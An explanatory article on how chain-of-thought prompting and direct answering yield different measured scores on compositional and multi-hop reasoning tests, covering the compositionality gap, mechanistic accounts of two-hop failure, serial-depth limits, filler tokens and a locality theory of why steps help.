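# How chain-of-thought prompting affects measured capability on tests of compositional generalisation

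## Compositional tests and the two ways of answering them

Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Someone who knows what "jump", "twice" and "turn left" mean can follow the instruction "jump twice and turn left" without having heard it before. Researchers test language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) for this ability by asking them to combine facts or skills they have learned separately. Scores depend heavily on how the model has to answer, and many models that fail when they must answer at once pass when they can write out the intermediate steps first.

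Suppose a model learns "Russ is married to Hay" from one document and "Hay was born in Showing" from another. No document mentions Russ and Showing together. An evaluator then asks where Russ's spouse was born. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented these people and this town so that no model could have read the answer beforehand. The evaluator can put the question in two ways:

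| | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Give the answer and nothing else | Answer step by step |
| Question | In which city was Russ's spouse born? | In which city was Russ's spouse born? |
| Correct reply | Showing | The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. |
| Is Hay written down? | No | Yes, before the answer |

Each of the two sentences about Russ and Hay is an atomic fact, one that a model can learn and an evaluator can ask for alone. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, write such facts as triplets of an entity, a relation and a second entity. The triplets (Russ, spouse, Hay) and (Hay, birthplace, Showing) share an entity, so they form a chain from Russ to Showing. A step from one fact to the next is a hop. The question about Russ's spouse needs two facts, so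 it is a two-hop question. Hay is the bridge entity, the unnamed intermediate answer that links the two facts. Any question whose answer requires two or more atomic facts or skills is a composite question.

A model that answers "Showing" at once, without having memorised that answer, has combined the facts inside the network. This is latent composition.

### How a held-out test works

The evaluator needs to be sure that the model knows the parts and has never seen them combined. If the model is trained for the purpose, the evaluator can arrange both by splitting the data. All the atomic facts go into training, along with some of the combinations so the model can learn what a composite question looks like and how to treat it. The evaluator uses the remaining combinations, called held-out combinations, as the test.

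Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the conditions compactly. Let P be the set of basic parts, R the set of rules for combining them, and C the set of combinations. A test is then compositional if

$$C_{train} \cap C_{test} = \emptyset, \qquad P_{test} \subseteq P_{train}, \qquad R_{test} \subseteq R_{train}.$$

The test uses only parts and rules that appeared in training, but combines them in ways that did not. An unfamiliar word or rule therefore cannot explain a model's failure on such a test.

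Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a much-copied version of this design in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. In one of their main settings, they generated 2,000 artificial entities and gave each one 20 relations, from a stock of 200, to other randomly chosen entities, which made 40,000 atomic facts. They split these facts into a 95% portion and a 5% portion and trained the model on both. The training data also included a random selection of the two-hop facts that follow from the 95% portion, about seven for every atomic fact. The remaining two-hop facts from that portion formed one test. The two-hop facts that follow from the 5% portion formed a second, harder test, because the training data contained those atomic facts only on their own, never in combination.

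Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with real places. Suppose the training data state that Paris is the capital of France, that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and that both countries are in Europe. They also state the combined fact that Paris is the capital of a country in Europe. Asking the same about Berlin tests a new instance of a familiar pattern, since the model has already seen "capital of" followed by "located in". Now suppose the data also state, separately, that Lima is the capital of Peru and that Peru has the Andes. Asking which natural feature belongs to the country whose capital is Lima requires a pattern, "capital of" followed by "has natural feature", that never occurred in training. A model can answer the Berlin question by having learned one particular combination of relations well, but the Lima question requires a more general ability to combine relations.

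The literature often calls both of the harder designs "out-of-distribution", but they are not quite the same. Wang and colleagues divided facts, not relations, so a pair of relations such as "wife" and "birth year" can occur in both training and the harder test. In that test, the model has to combine facts that were not part of any combination in training. The Lima example also has a new pair of relations. A headline about "unseen combinations" can refer to any of these designs, so it is worth checking which one is meant.

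*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes a method from 2020 that measures how compositional a split is, using two values between 0 and 1. Atom divergence measures how much the frequencies of the individual parts differ between training and test, and compound divergence does the same for combinations of parts. A good compositional test has low atom divergence and high compound divergence.

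### The main kinds of test

Command-to-action tasks are the oldest kind of compositional test in common use. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, in which a model translates commands such as "jump left" into sequences of actions such as LTURN JUMP. SCAN has 20,910 commands, built from only 13 words. The paper splits them into training and test sets at random, by length (the test commands need longer action sequences than any in training), and by withholding one verb, so that the model sees "jump" alone in training but never "jump twice". The recurrent networks of 2017 did well on the random split and badly on the length split, which is one reason the choice of split gets so much attention.

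Multi-hop questions, like the one about Russ's spouse, chain facts about people, places or things. Some use invented facts, and others use facts that models learned in training, such as "Which chemical element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?"

In the third kind of test, a model applies a chain of simple operations to a string of letters. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 such operations and holds out particular sequences of them, because new strings alone would not make the test compositional.

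String operations have exposed a weakness in the whole approach, which is that a combination can be absent from the training data and still be equivalent to one that is present. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, give the example of three operations: keep only the vowels, return the most frequent letter, and sort alphabetically. Applied in that order, they turn "banana" into "a". Finding the most frequent letter first, then sorting, then keeping the vowels also returns "a", and the two orders agree for every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel. A model that has learned one order can therefore answer for the other without composing anything. When Pruthi and colleagues removed such equivalences between training and test, the accuracy of small models trained only on final answers fell to near zero, which showed that their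 earlier success had come mostly from the overlap.

The problem is worse with commercial models because outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. *ORDER* (2026) attributes modern models' success on SCAN to the presence of SCAN's rules in their training text. Training a model on invented facts avoids this problem, but the model may not store a fact learned in brief extra training the same way as one that appeared in thousands of documents.

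### The compositionality gap

A wrong answer to a composite question has two possible causes: the model does not know one of the facts, or it knows them all and does not put them together. Press and colleagues introduced a measure in 2022 to isolate the second cause, the compositionality gap. The evaluator asks for each atomic fact separately, sets aside every composite question for which the model misses one, and counts the failures among the rest:

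$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{\text{composite questions answered wrongly, with all their atomic facts answered correctly}}{\text{composite questions with all their atomic facts answered correctly}}$$

Suppose a model is given 100 two-hop questions and can state both facts needed for 60 of them. If it answers 15 of those 60 correctly, its gap is 45/60, or 75%. The calculation excludes the other 40 questions, for which the model can't state both facts.

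The original measurements are now out of date, since Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, using questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic knowledge. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, applied the same measure to newer models on four tasks, giving each model ten example questions with answers but no reasoning. In the Llama 3 family, the compositionality gap fell from 72% for the smallest model they tested, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the drop came among the smaller models, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion models.

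Papers calculate the gap differently. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark whose questions combine a commonsense step with an arithmetic step, subtracts the score on the combined questions from the score on the separate steps. Models solve both steps separately in 80% of cases and the combined question in 51%, a gap of 29 points. For a model with those scores, the formula above would give a gap of at least 36%, because it takes the 29 points as a share of the 80% rather than of all questions. Figures from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. There is also some doubt about what counts as knowing a fact, and *Composition Collapse* (2026) requires more than the usual single check before counting a question.

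### Prompting for steps and training on steps

"Chain of thought" can refer to how a model answers or to how it was trained. Chain-of-thought prompting affects only how it answers. The evaluator asks the model to write intermediate steps before its answer, and the model's parameters stay unchanged. The score obtained this way is the step-by-step score, and the score when the model answers directly is the direct score.

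Chain-of-thought training changes the model by teaching it to write intermediate steps, using examples that contain them. In the setup of Yao and colleagues, a model trained without steps would learn to answer "Russ, spouse, birthplace" with "Showing". A model trained with steps would learn to output "Hay" first and then, with "Hay" now part of its input, "Showing". Training on steps may therefore give a model a skill it lacked, whereas prompting can only use skills it already has. The field's terms can obscure this difference. The "direct" and "step-by-step" models of Pruthi and colleagues, for example, differ in what they were trained to output, not in how the question was phrased.

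Reasoning models are trained, often by rewarding correct final answers, to write out a long chain of steps by default, sometimes out of the user's sight. Their scores are therefore step-by-step scores even when the prompt doesn't ask for steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that does not reason by default. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models differed less, with gaps of 31% and 41%. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that o4-mini is proprietary and that the cause of its improvement is hard to identify.

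Getting a direct score from a reasoning model takes some effort, and occasionally the developer offers no way to switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, had this problem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. He wrote the start of the model's reply himself so that it would go straight to the answer, and marked any response that still included reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a slight chance that some reasoning was hidden, which would make the direct scores too high.

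### Why a capability needs a stated answering condition

One model can thus have two scores on the same questions. If it writes "Hay", the name becomes part of the text it continues from, and it only has to answer the one-hop question of where Hay was born. If it may not write anything before answering, it has to both find Hay and use Hay within the network. The direct score therefore measures latent composition, while the step-by-step score measures whether the model can reach the answer when it has room to write. The claim that "the model can combine these facts" is incomplete without the condition under which it holds.

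Both conditions are worth testing, even when a model scores high in one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model able to take two hops in each written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep as a one-hop model in a chain of the same length. In the same work, models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), did not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-hop question about birth years, even though the prompt supplied all the facts.

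"Direct" scores need some specification because they depend on the prompt. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler, which contains no reasoning but gives the network more positions at which to compute. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro went from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 went from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions. All of these count as direct scores, but testing only the plain prompt would have understated what the models could do.

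This kind of work is called elicitation, which means trying to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. Asking for written steps takes about the least effort of any form of elicitation. Other forms include better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing time and additional training. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that on certain tasks differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave recent models repeated attempts and ten to a thousand times the usual allowance of tokens. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the point where published evaluations normally stop. Their methods were deliberately simple, so they treat the results as a lower bound on what elicitation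 can achieve. They recommend that evaluators report scores across a range of amounts of computing and state the test conditions.

How much elicitation is enough depends on what the score is for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that elicitation effort in tests for dangerous capabilities should match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. By that standard, reporting only a direct-answer score is not enough, because anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it to work step by step.

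## Why combining two facts without writing the first one down is hard

To answer "Showing", a model has to find Hay and then use Hay to find Showing while computing a single token. Most language models are transformers, which run their layers in a fixed order, so few layers are left after the first lookup for a second one that depends on its result.

### One pass through the layers

A transformer turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and sends these states through a stack of layers. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers, and the 70-billion version has 80. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step then changes each token's state separately. Research suggests that models store facts mostly in the feed-forward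 steps. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

Suppose the model has to complete the sentence "The birthplace of the spouse of Russ is". If it combines the facts one after the other, the pass goes roughly like this:

1. In the early layers, the state at "Russ" picks up the words "spouse of" and comes to represent Hay.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries Hay to the last token, "is".
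3. In the later layers, the network combines Hay with "birthplace" and arrives at Showing.

Within a forward pass, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and towards later tokens, but never back to an earlier layer. If layer 20 produces the name Hay and the network stores Hay's birthplace only in layer 10, the network cannot use that fact in the same pass.

Writing down the bridge entity removes this obstacle. The network outputs "Hay", adds it to the text and starts a new pass, in which "Hay" enters at the first layer, so every layer is available for finding the birthplace. The word also enters in the same form as it did in the training document containing Hay's birthplace, which may matter as much as the extra layers.

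### The evidence for lookups that finish too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence in six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To exclude guesses, they dropped queries that a model could still answer with part of the first fact removed (in this example, the song title or the word "performer"). They compared queries that each model answered correctly with queries it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

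The Patchscopes method inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe an entity, and the description indicates what the state contained. It recovered the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer usually appeared in later layers, at the last token. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for correctly answered queries, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 9 on average and the answer at about layer 14.

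When a model failed, the bridge entity tended to appear later. In the same Llama model, it appeared at layer 12 on average, rather than layer 9. In two of the six models, however, it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

Biran and colleagues ran a more direct test, called back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the pass continue, so that the state went through the layers in between again. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the token. But they counted a case as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer network has hundreds of pairs. The figures therefore show how many failures a well-chosen patch could repair, but nobody would know in advance which pair to choose.

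In the failed two-hop cases that *Back Attention* (2025) describes, information about the bridge entity did not reach the last token until layer 28, so only layers 28 to 31 could use it. The model then tended to answer with the bridge entity itself. In the running example, it would give "Hay" as the birthplace.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If models always worked hop by hop, the bridge entity would have to appear in an earlier layer than the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions of up to four hops, using Patchscopes on GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity did appear first on average. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, however, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

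Individual questions vary a good deal around these averages. Among correctly answered questions for which both entities could be read from Llama 3's hidden states, the answer came first, contrary to the expected order, in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop cases.

Liu and colleagues propose that models recall facts by association as well as in sequence. Each word of the question makes related entities more likely, so the answer can appear at the last token before the network has computed every link. Deeper attention layers then select among the candidates. On this view, back-patching helps because it strengthens the early recall of the answer, and a written "Hay" helps because it gives the model another strong cue. Both effects also fit the timing account, so the success of written steps alone cannot show which account is correct.

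A network may not use an entity that a probe can read from its hidden state. Liu and colleagues therefore disturbed the hidden states and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last tokens lowered it more than disturbing them at the subject of the question. In Llama 3, the stronger model, disturbing the last tokens had much less effect. Early association thus seems to matter most where step-by-step lookup is weak. It also depends on names appearing together in the training text. A model may have read a real person's name near the answer many times, but no document mentions Russ and Showing together. The finding therefore weakens the strict hop-by-hop account more for familiar facts than for invented ones.

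### Output form and input form

Layer order alone does not explain the results with invented facts. Balesni and colleagues reason that if a network stored facts in random layers, the two facts behind a question would be in the right order about half the time, or more often if it stored some facts twice. A model limited only by layer order should therefore get at least half of its two-hop questions right. Their models stayed at chance level, even after training meant to force the facts into the right layers.

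Another possible cause is that the model represents the same person differently in the two facts. When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce a hidden state that makes "Hay" the next word. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to "Hay" as a word in the input. Learning these facts doesn't require the two internal representations of Hay to match, so the layers that store the birthplace may fail to retrieve it from the representation that the spouse lookup produces.

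*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) tested this in a small transformer. The researchers replaced the bridge entity in the second question with the hidden state that the network had produced when asked for that entity. If the two forms were interchangeable, the network would have given the answer, but it failed completely. The researchers then added an exercise to the training data in which the network had to return each bridge entity unchanged ("Hay" in, "Hay" out). With this "identity bridge", networks that had never seen two-hop questions began to answer them. Accuracy was close to 100% in the simplest setting and fell as each starting entity took part in more combinations.

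Theoretical results support this, at least for very simple networks. Lin and colleagues prove that a one-layer model ranks the right answer first on every held-out two-hop question if training includes the identity exercise, and on none if it does not. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar result by treating composition as analogy. "Russ's spouse" and "Hay" both lead to the output "Hay", so training gives them similar internal representations, and what the model learns about one carries over to the other.

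But a one-layer network cannot perform two lookups in sequence, so it learns a direct link from Russ to Showing, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. They found signs of the same shortcut in large pretrained models. After these models were trained on single facts, correct two-hop answers went together with a stronger direct association between the first entity and the answer, even in prompts that left out the relation connecting the first entity to the bridge. A model can therefore pass a held-out test without using the bridge entity as a separate step.

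Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, located the mismatch in particular layers. They trained an eight-layer transformer on Wang and colleagues' artificial facts, only some of which also appeared in training as parts of combinations. Success depended on the fact needed for the second hop:

| Facts that had also appeared in training combinations | Standard network | Looped network |
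|---|---|---|
| Both facts | Perfect | 100% |
| Only the second fact | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Only the first fact | Near chance | 97% |
| Neither fact | Near chance | 84% |

For an atomic fact, the lower layers retrieved the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. The upper layers were therefore not trained to look up that fact from an intermediate result, so the network failed on two-hop questions that required them to do so.

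The looped network in the table runs the same four layers twice, so the layers that handle the second hop are the ones that learned to read ordinary input. Looping also raised the similarity between the two forms of the bridge entity from about 0 to 0.81, where 0 means that two states are unrelated and 1 means that they point in the same direction. On questions built from real Wikidata facts, a looped network of the same type still scored 66% when neither fact had appeared in a training combination.

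One result that could count against the hypothesis is a network that fails to combine the facts even though its internal form of Hay works well when put in place of the input word. Another is a network that combines separately learned facts even though the two forms clearly do not match.

Balesni and colleagues report a partial counterexample to the mismatch explanation. They taught models an invented fact about a person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. The models had learned the two facts separately, yet they answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. Pretraining may already have aligned the two forms of a familiar name such as "Scala". Lin and colleagues find that ordinary pretraining teaches models to repeat a given token, which is much like the identity exercise. But the invented people also had names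 that were single tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, and a model that can repeat "Hay" still fails to say where Russ's spouse, Hay, was born, so being able to copy a name is evidently not enough. The mismatch explanation is well supported in small networks trained from scratch, but remains plausible but incomplete for large ones.

### Limits on serial computation

There are also mathematical limits on what any transformer can do in one pass. Balesni and colleagues describe a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class is defined using circuits, which break a computation into simple operations. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Problems in TC⁰ can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed however long the input becomes, using operations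 that can count how many of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that written steps enlarge the class of solvable problems. This is because, as in the running example, each written token starts another pass, so the chain of dependent operations can keep growing.

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduces a measure for actual models. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. A written word that people can interpret ends one chain and begins another. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the calculated upper limits on this depth range from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

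The numbers are so much larger than the number of layers because each operation may take only two inputs. Adding up 1,024 numbers, for example, takes ten rounds of adding in pairs, and every layer contains several such sums. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

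Here L is the number of layers, d the length of each hidden state and S the number of tokens in the text. With 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 8,192 tokens, the depth is 32 × (48 + 13 + 17), or 2,496. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32 operations, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in openly available models, and by their count none exceeds 17,000. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper limit of 21,235 for one Gemma 4 model, but counting methods differ, and only figures from the same method are comparable.

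New designs could quickly add depth. A model that fed its hidden state back into the first layer, in place of a word, would multiply its depth by the number of times it did this. Running the same layers in a loop also adds depth if it increases the total number of layers in a pass. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may use such a loop, and a statement by the company's chief scientist that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. For models of this kind, a high direct score would be weaker evidence of what an ordinary transformer can do in one pass.

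None of this explains why a model with dozens of layers fails on two-hop questions. Two lookups need only a small, fixed amount of serial computation, and in the queries that Llama 3 answered correctly, the answer appeared less than halfway through its layers. Zhang and colleagues' standard eight-layer network answered some two-hop questions perfectly and others at chance level, and looping the network fixed most of the failures without adding layers. The successes and failures differed in where the network could use each fact and in what form. Depth limits become important for long chains of dependent steps, where a single pass eventually runs out of layers however well the model was trained.

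### Evidence that models do combine facts internally

The programming-language experiment shows that latent composition is possible, because no document could have linked the invented people to the creators of their favourite languages. Further evidence comes from a 2025 study, cited by Balesni and colleagues, in which Lindsey and colleagues examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another as it produces an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found two-hop circuits, in which the model works out the intermediate entity and uses it, alongside shortcut circuits that lead to the answer more directly. Yao and colleagues report a two-stage circuit in models that had chain-of-thought training.

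Liu and colleagues point to earlier work in which models still answered certain multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. A correct direct answer may therefore come from composition, association or both, which makes individual answers hard to interpret. To tell composition from association, a researcher has to change the bridge entity inside the network and see whether the answer changes with it, or use facts for which no association could exist.

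### What filler tokens add

Greenblatt raised the direct scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 by adding filler numbers after his questions. This was surprising because earlier tests on commercial models had found no benefit, and small transformers could learn to use filler only with special training.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had reinforcement learning for written reasoning. The table gives accuracy without and with filler:

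| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop letter question | Last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Adding two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Chained equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, because those tokens cannot carry information about a question that comes after them. The effect is not universal, since a large Qwen 3 model improved slightly on the letter questions but not on addition.

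Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results from the hidden states at the filler positions. In the addition task, the two atomic numbers appeared at different points along the dots, followed by their sum in the late layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were present but the sum was missing. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, which is the kind of failure the compositionality gap measures.

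The model's answers also depended on its states at the filler positions. In a simpler task, where the model had to recall one fact and add a given number, Brauer and colleagues copied these states from one question into another that needed a different fact. The model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidate tokens.

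Filler still helps much less than a written step. It gives the network more positions at which to work in parallel, but it barely lengthens the chain of dependent operations. A dot is the same whatever the upper layers have computed, so it carries none of their results back to the first layer. If the network identifies Hay only after the layers that store the birthplace, a hundred dots will not bring Hay back to those layers, but writing the word "Hay" will.

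## Which facts appear together in training, and when steps help

Writing "Hay" before answering "Showing" can help a model even though it already knew both facts. The order of the layers and the form in which the network stores each fact explain part of the benefit, but the training data matter too. A model that has often read about two things together can learn directly how they are related, but if it has read about each only alongside some third thing, it may have to infer the relation from how each relates to the third.

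In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue that written steps help when each training document covers a small group of related things and these groups overlap. They call this property locality, meaning that things that strongly influence each other tend to appear in the same document. Ordinary text has it to some degree, since an article usually keeps to a few connected topics. Human experience has it too, because people observe only what is near them in space and time.

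### Estimating a relationship through a third thing

Suppose that overnight rain (A) tends to raise a river (B), and that a high river tends to stop a ferry (C). Weather reports mention rain and river levels, and ferry notices mention river levels and cancellations, but no document mentions both rain and the ferry. A model can still work out how likely a cancellation is after rain, by considering each possible state of the river and adding up the results:

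$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

The formula holds if A and C are independent given B. In the example, this means that once the river level is known, the rain gives no further information about the ferry. If rain also stopped the ferry by reducing visibility, the formula would leave out that effect. The model would then need data on how rain and river level together affect the ferry, and no document contains all three.

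Let 1 stand for "yes" and 0 for "no", and suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| Probability | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P(A=1) | It rains overnight | 0.5 |
| P(B=1 given A=1) | The river is high after rain | 0.9 |
| P(B=1 given A=0) | The river is high after a dry night | 0.1 |
| P(C=1 given B=1) | The ferry stops when the river is high | 0.8 |
| P(C=1 given B=0) | The ferry stops when the river is low | 0.1 |

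The chance of a cancellation after rain is then

$$P(C{=}1 \mid A{=}1) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73.$$

After a dry night, the same sum gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.17. Since it rains on half of all nights, the ferry stops on 45% of days overall, which is the base rate. A model that never saw A with C tends to give this base rate as its answer whether or not it rained, because it has learned how often the ferry stops but not how that depends on rain.

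The question about Russ's spouse is a special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Russ's spouse is certainly Hay, so only one term of the sum remains, and that term gives Hay's birthplace.

### The theorem on the reasoning gap

The reasoning gap is the difference in error between direct answering and answering through intermediate steps. Prystawski and colleagues prove that it exists in a simplified setting, which rests on four assumptions:

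- The variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, and each has a finite number of possible values.
- The training data contain only pairs of neighbours in the chain.
- The learner is ideal, in that it finds the probabilities q that make the quantity R(q) below as small as possible.
- For each link in the chain, the probabilities of arriving at any given value add up to 1 across all starting values.

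The quantity is

$$R(q) = H(p,q) + H(u,q).$$

H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the learner's probabilities fit a distribution less well. The first term measures the fit to the training data, p. The second term discourages overconfidence by measuring the fit to u, which gives every possibility the same probability.

For neighbouring variables, both terms apply, and the best compromise is a mixture of the true probability and an even guess. For variables further apart, the training data contribute nothing. Only the second term is left, so the learner guesses evenly. If the learner instead goes through the variables in between, it chains together several mixtures, each of which contains some of the truth. With k possible values, the result on average is

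$$\text{chained estimate} = w \times \text{true probability} + (1-w) \times \frac{1}{k},$$

where w is between 0 and 1. The direct estimate is just 1/k. The squared bias of the chained estimate (the squared distance between its average and the truth) is therefore (1 − w)² times that of the direct estimate, which makes it smaller unless the even guess is exactly right. The weight w shrinks with every link, so the advantage is smaller for long chains.

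The fourth assumption excludes cases in which a guess of 0.5 happens to be right while the chained estimate is slightly off. The ferry example does not satisfy it, because 0.8 and 0.1 add up to 0.9, but steps still help. If the learner puts a weight of 0.9 on the truth for each link, it estimates a 0.86 chance of a high river after rain, and a cancellation chance of 0.77 when the river is high and 0.14 when it is low. Chaining these estimates gives 0.68, which is closer to the true value of 0.73 than the direct guess of 0.5.

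That direct guess differs from the base rate of 0.45. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not explain why real transformers' estimates move towards base rates for pairs that never appeared together in training.

The theorem also concerns the average over many chains. A single chain about the ferry would have the river either high, giving 80%, or low, giving 10%, so it would never give 73%. In the experiments described below, estimates from one or two chains were worse than direct answers, and steps helped once the researchers averaged over more than three. When a fact is certain, such as Hay's birthplace, one correct chain is enough.

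### Testing it on invented networks

To find out whether transformers show the same gap, Prystawski and colleagues randomly generated 100 Bayesian networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. A Bayesian network specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. In each network, they picked the 50 pairs of variables that carried the most information about each other without being directly linked, and held out 25 of these pairs from training. They then kept the 10 networks whose held-out pairs were most strongly related, so that a model could not score well by guessing base rates.

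The training data contained a million texts for each network, which listed variables and their values in lines such as "X42=1". In the local version, each text covered one variable and those within a short distance of it in the network, with about a fifth of them left out at random. The wrongly local version grouped variables in the same way but used a different network to choose the groups, so the variables in a text were often only weakly related. In the fully observed version, each text listed nearly all 100 variables. No text in any version included both variables from a held-out pair.

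The models were small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, with about 33 million parameters. The researchers gave each model the value of one variable in a held-out pair and had it estimate the other in four ways:

| Method | What comes between the given value and the answer |
|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing |
| Scaffolded | The variables that connect the pair, which the researchers choose and the model fills in |
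| Free | Whatever variables and values the model writes before it reaches the target |
| Irrelevant steps | As many variables as in the scaffolded method, none of them from the connecting set |

They averaged over ten chains for every method except the direct one. They asked four questions about each pair, for a total of 1,000 per type of training data, and measured the mean squared error between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

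With local data, the scaffolded and free methods both had clearly lower errors than direct answering. Irrelevant steps gave no such benefit, although they gave the model just as many variables to fill in, so the gain in these small models came from what the steps contained. The comparison with irrelevant steps matters because Greenblatt's filler numbers raised scores without containing any reasoning.

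The free method did about as well as the scaffolded one, so the models could find useful steps without help. After training on local data, 71% of the free chains contained variables that accounted for all of the given variable's influence on the target, compared with 34% after training on wrongly local data. The figure for fully observed data was 69%, but Prystawski and colleagues think this is because those models wrote so many variables that the right ones were likely to be among them. They also report that one or two intermediate variables were generally enough to connect the given variable to the target, which makes the questions comparable to two-hop and three-hop ones.

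### When steps made no difference

Steps gave no substantial advantage after training on fully observed data, even though the held-out pairs never appeared together in that data either. So it is not enough for a pair to be absent from training. For steps to help, the model must also have learned the links between the pair well, which is probably harder when every text lists nearly a hundred variables, most of them irrelevant to one another.

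Wrongly local data failed because variables that shared a text were mostly unrelated, so the models learned few relationships that they could chain. Their direct answers for held-out pairs stayed near the base rates, with a mean squared difference of 0.02 to 0.03. For models trained on local data, the difference was about 0.115, so their direct answers were often wrong without being close to the base rates. The ferry model that always answers 45% is more like the models trained on wrongly local data than those trained on local data.

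The clearest evidence about direct answering comes from the 25 strong pairs in each network that the researchers did not hold out. Models with local data did not need steps on these pairs. Their direct answers had a mean squared error of only 0.003 to 0.004, a typical miss of about 6 percentage points. For models with wrongly local data, the error was 0.052 to 0.056, or about 23 points.

These pairs were not neighbours in the network either, but their variables had appeared in the same texts, so the models could have learned each relationship as a single association. An evaluator who looked only at the network's structure would count questions about these pairs as composite and might take correct direct answers as evidence of latent composition. The same model answered one question directly and needed steps for another of similar structure, depending on whether the variables had appeared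 together in training.

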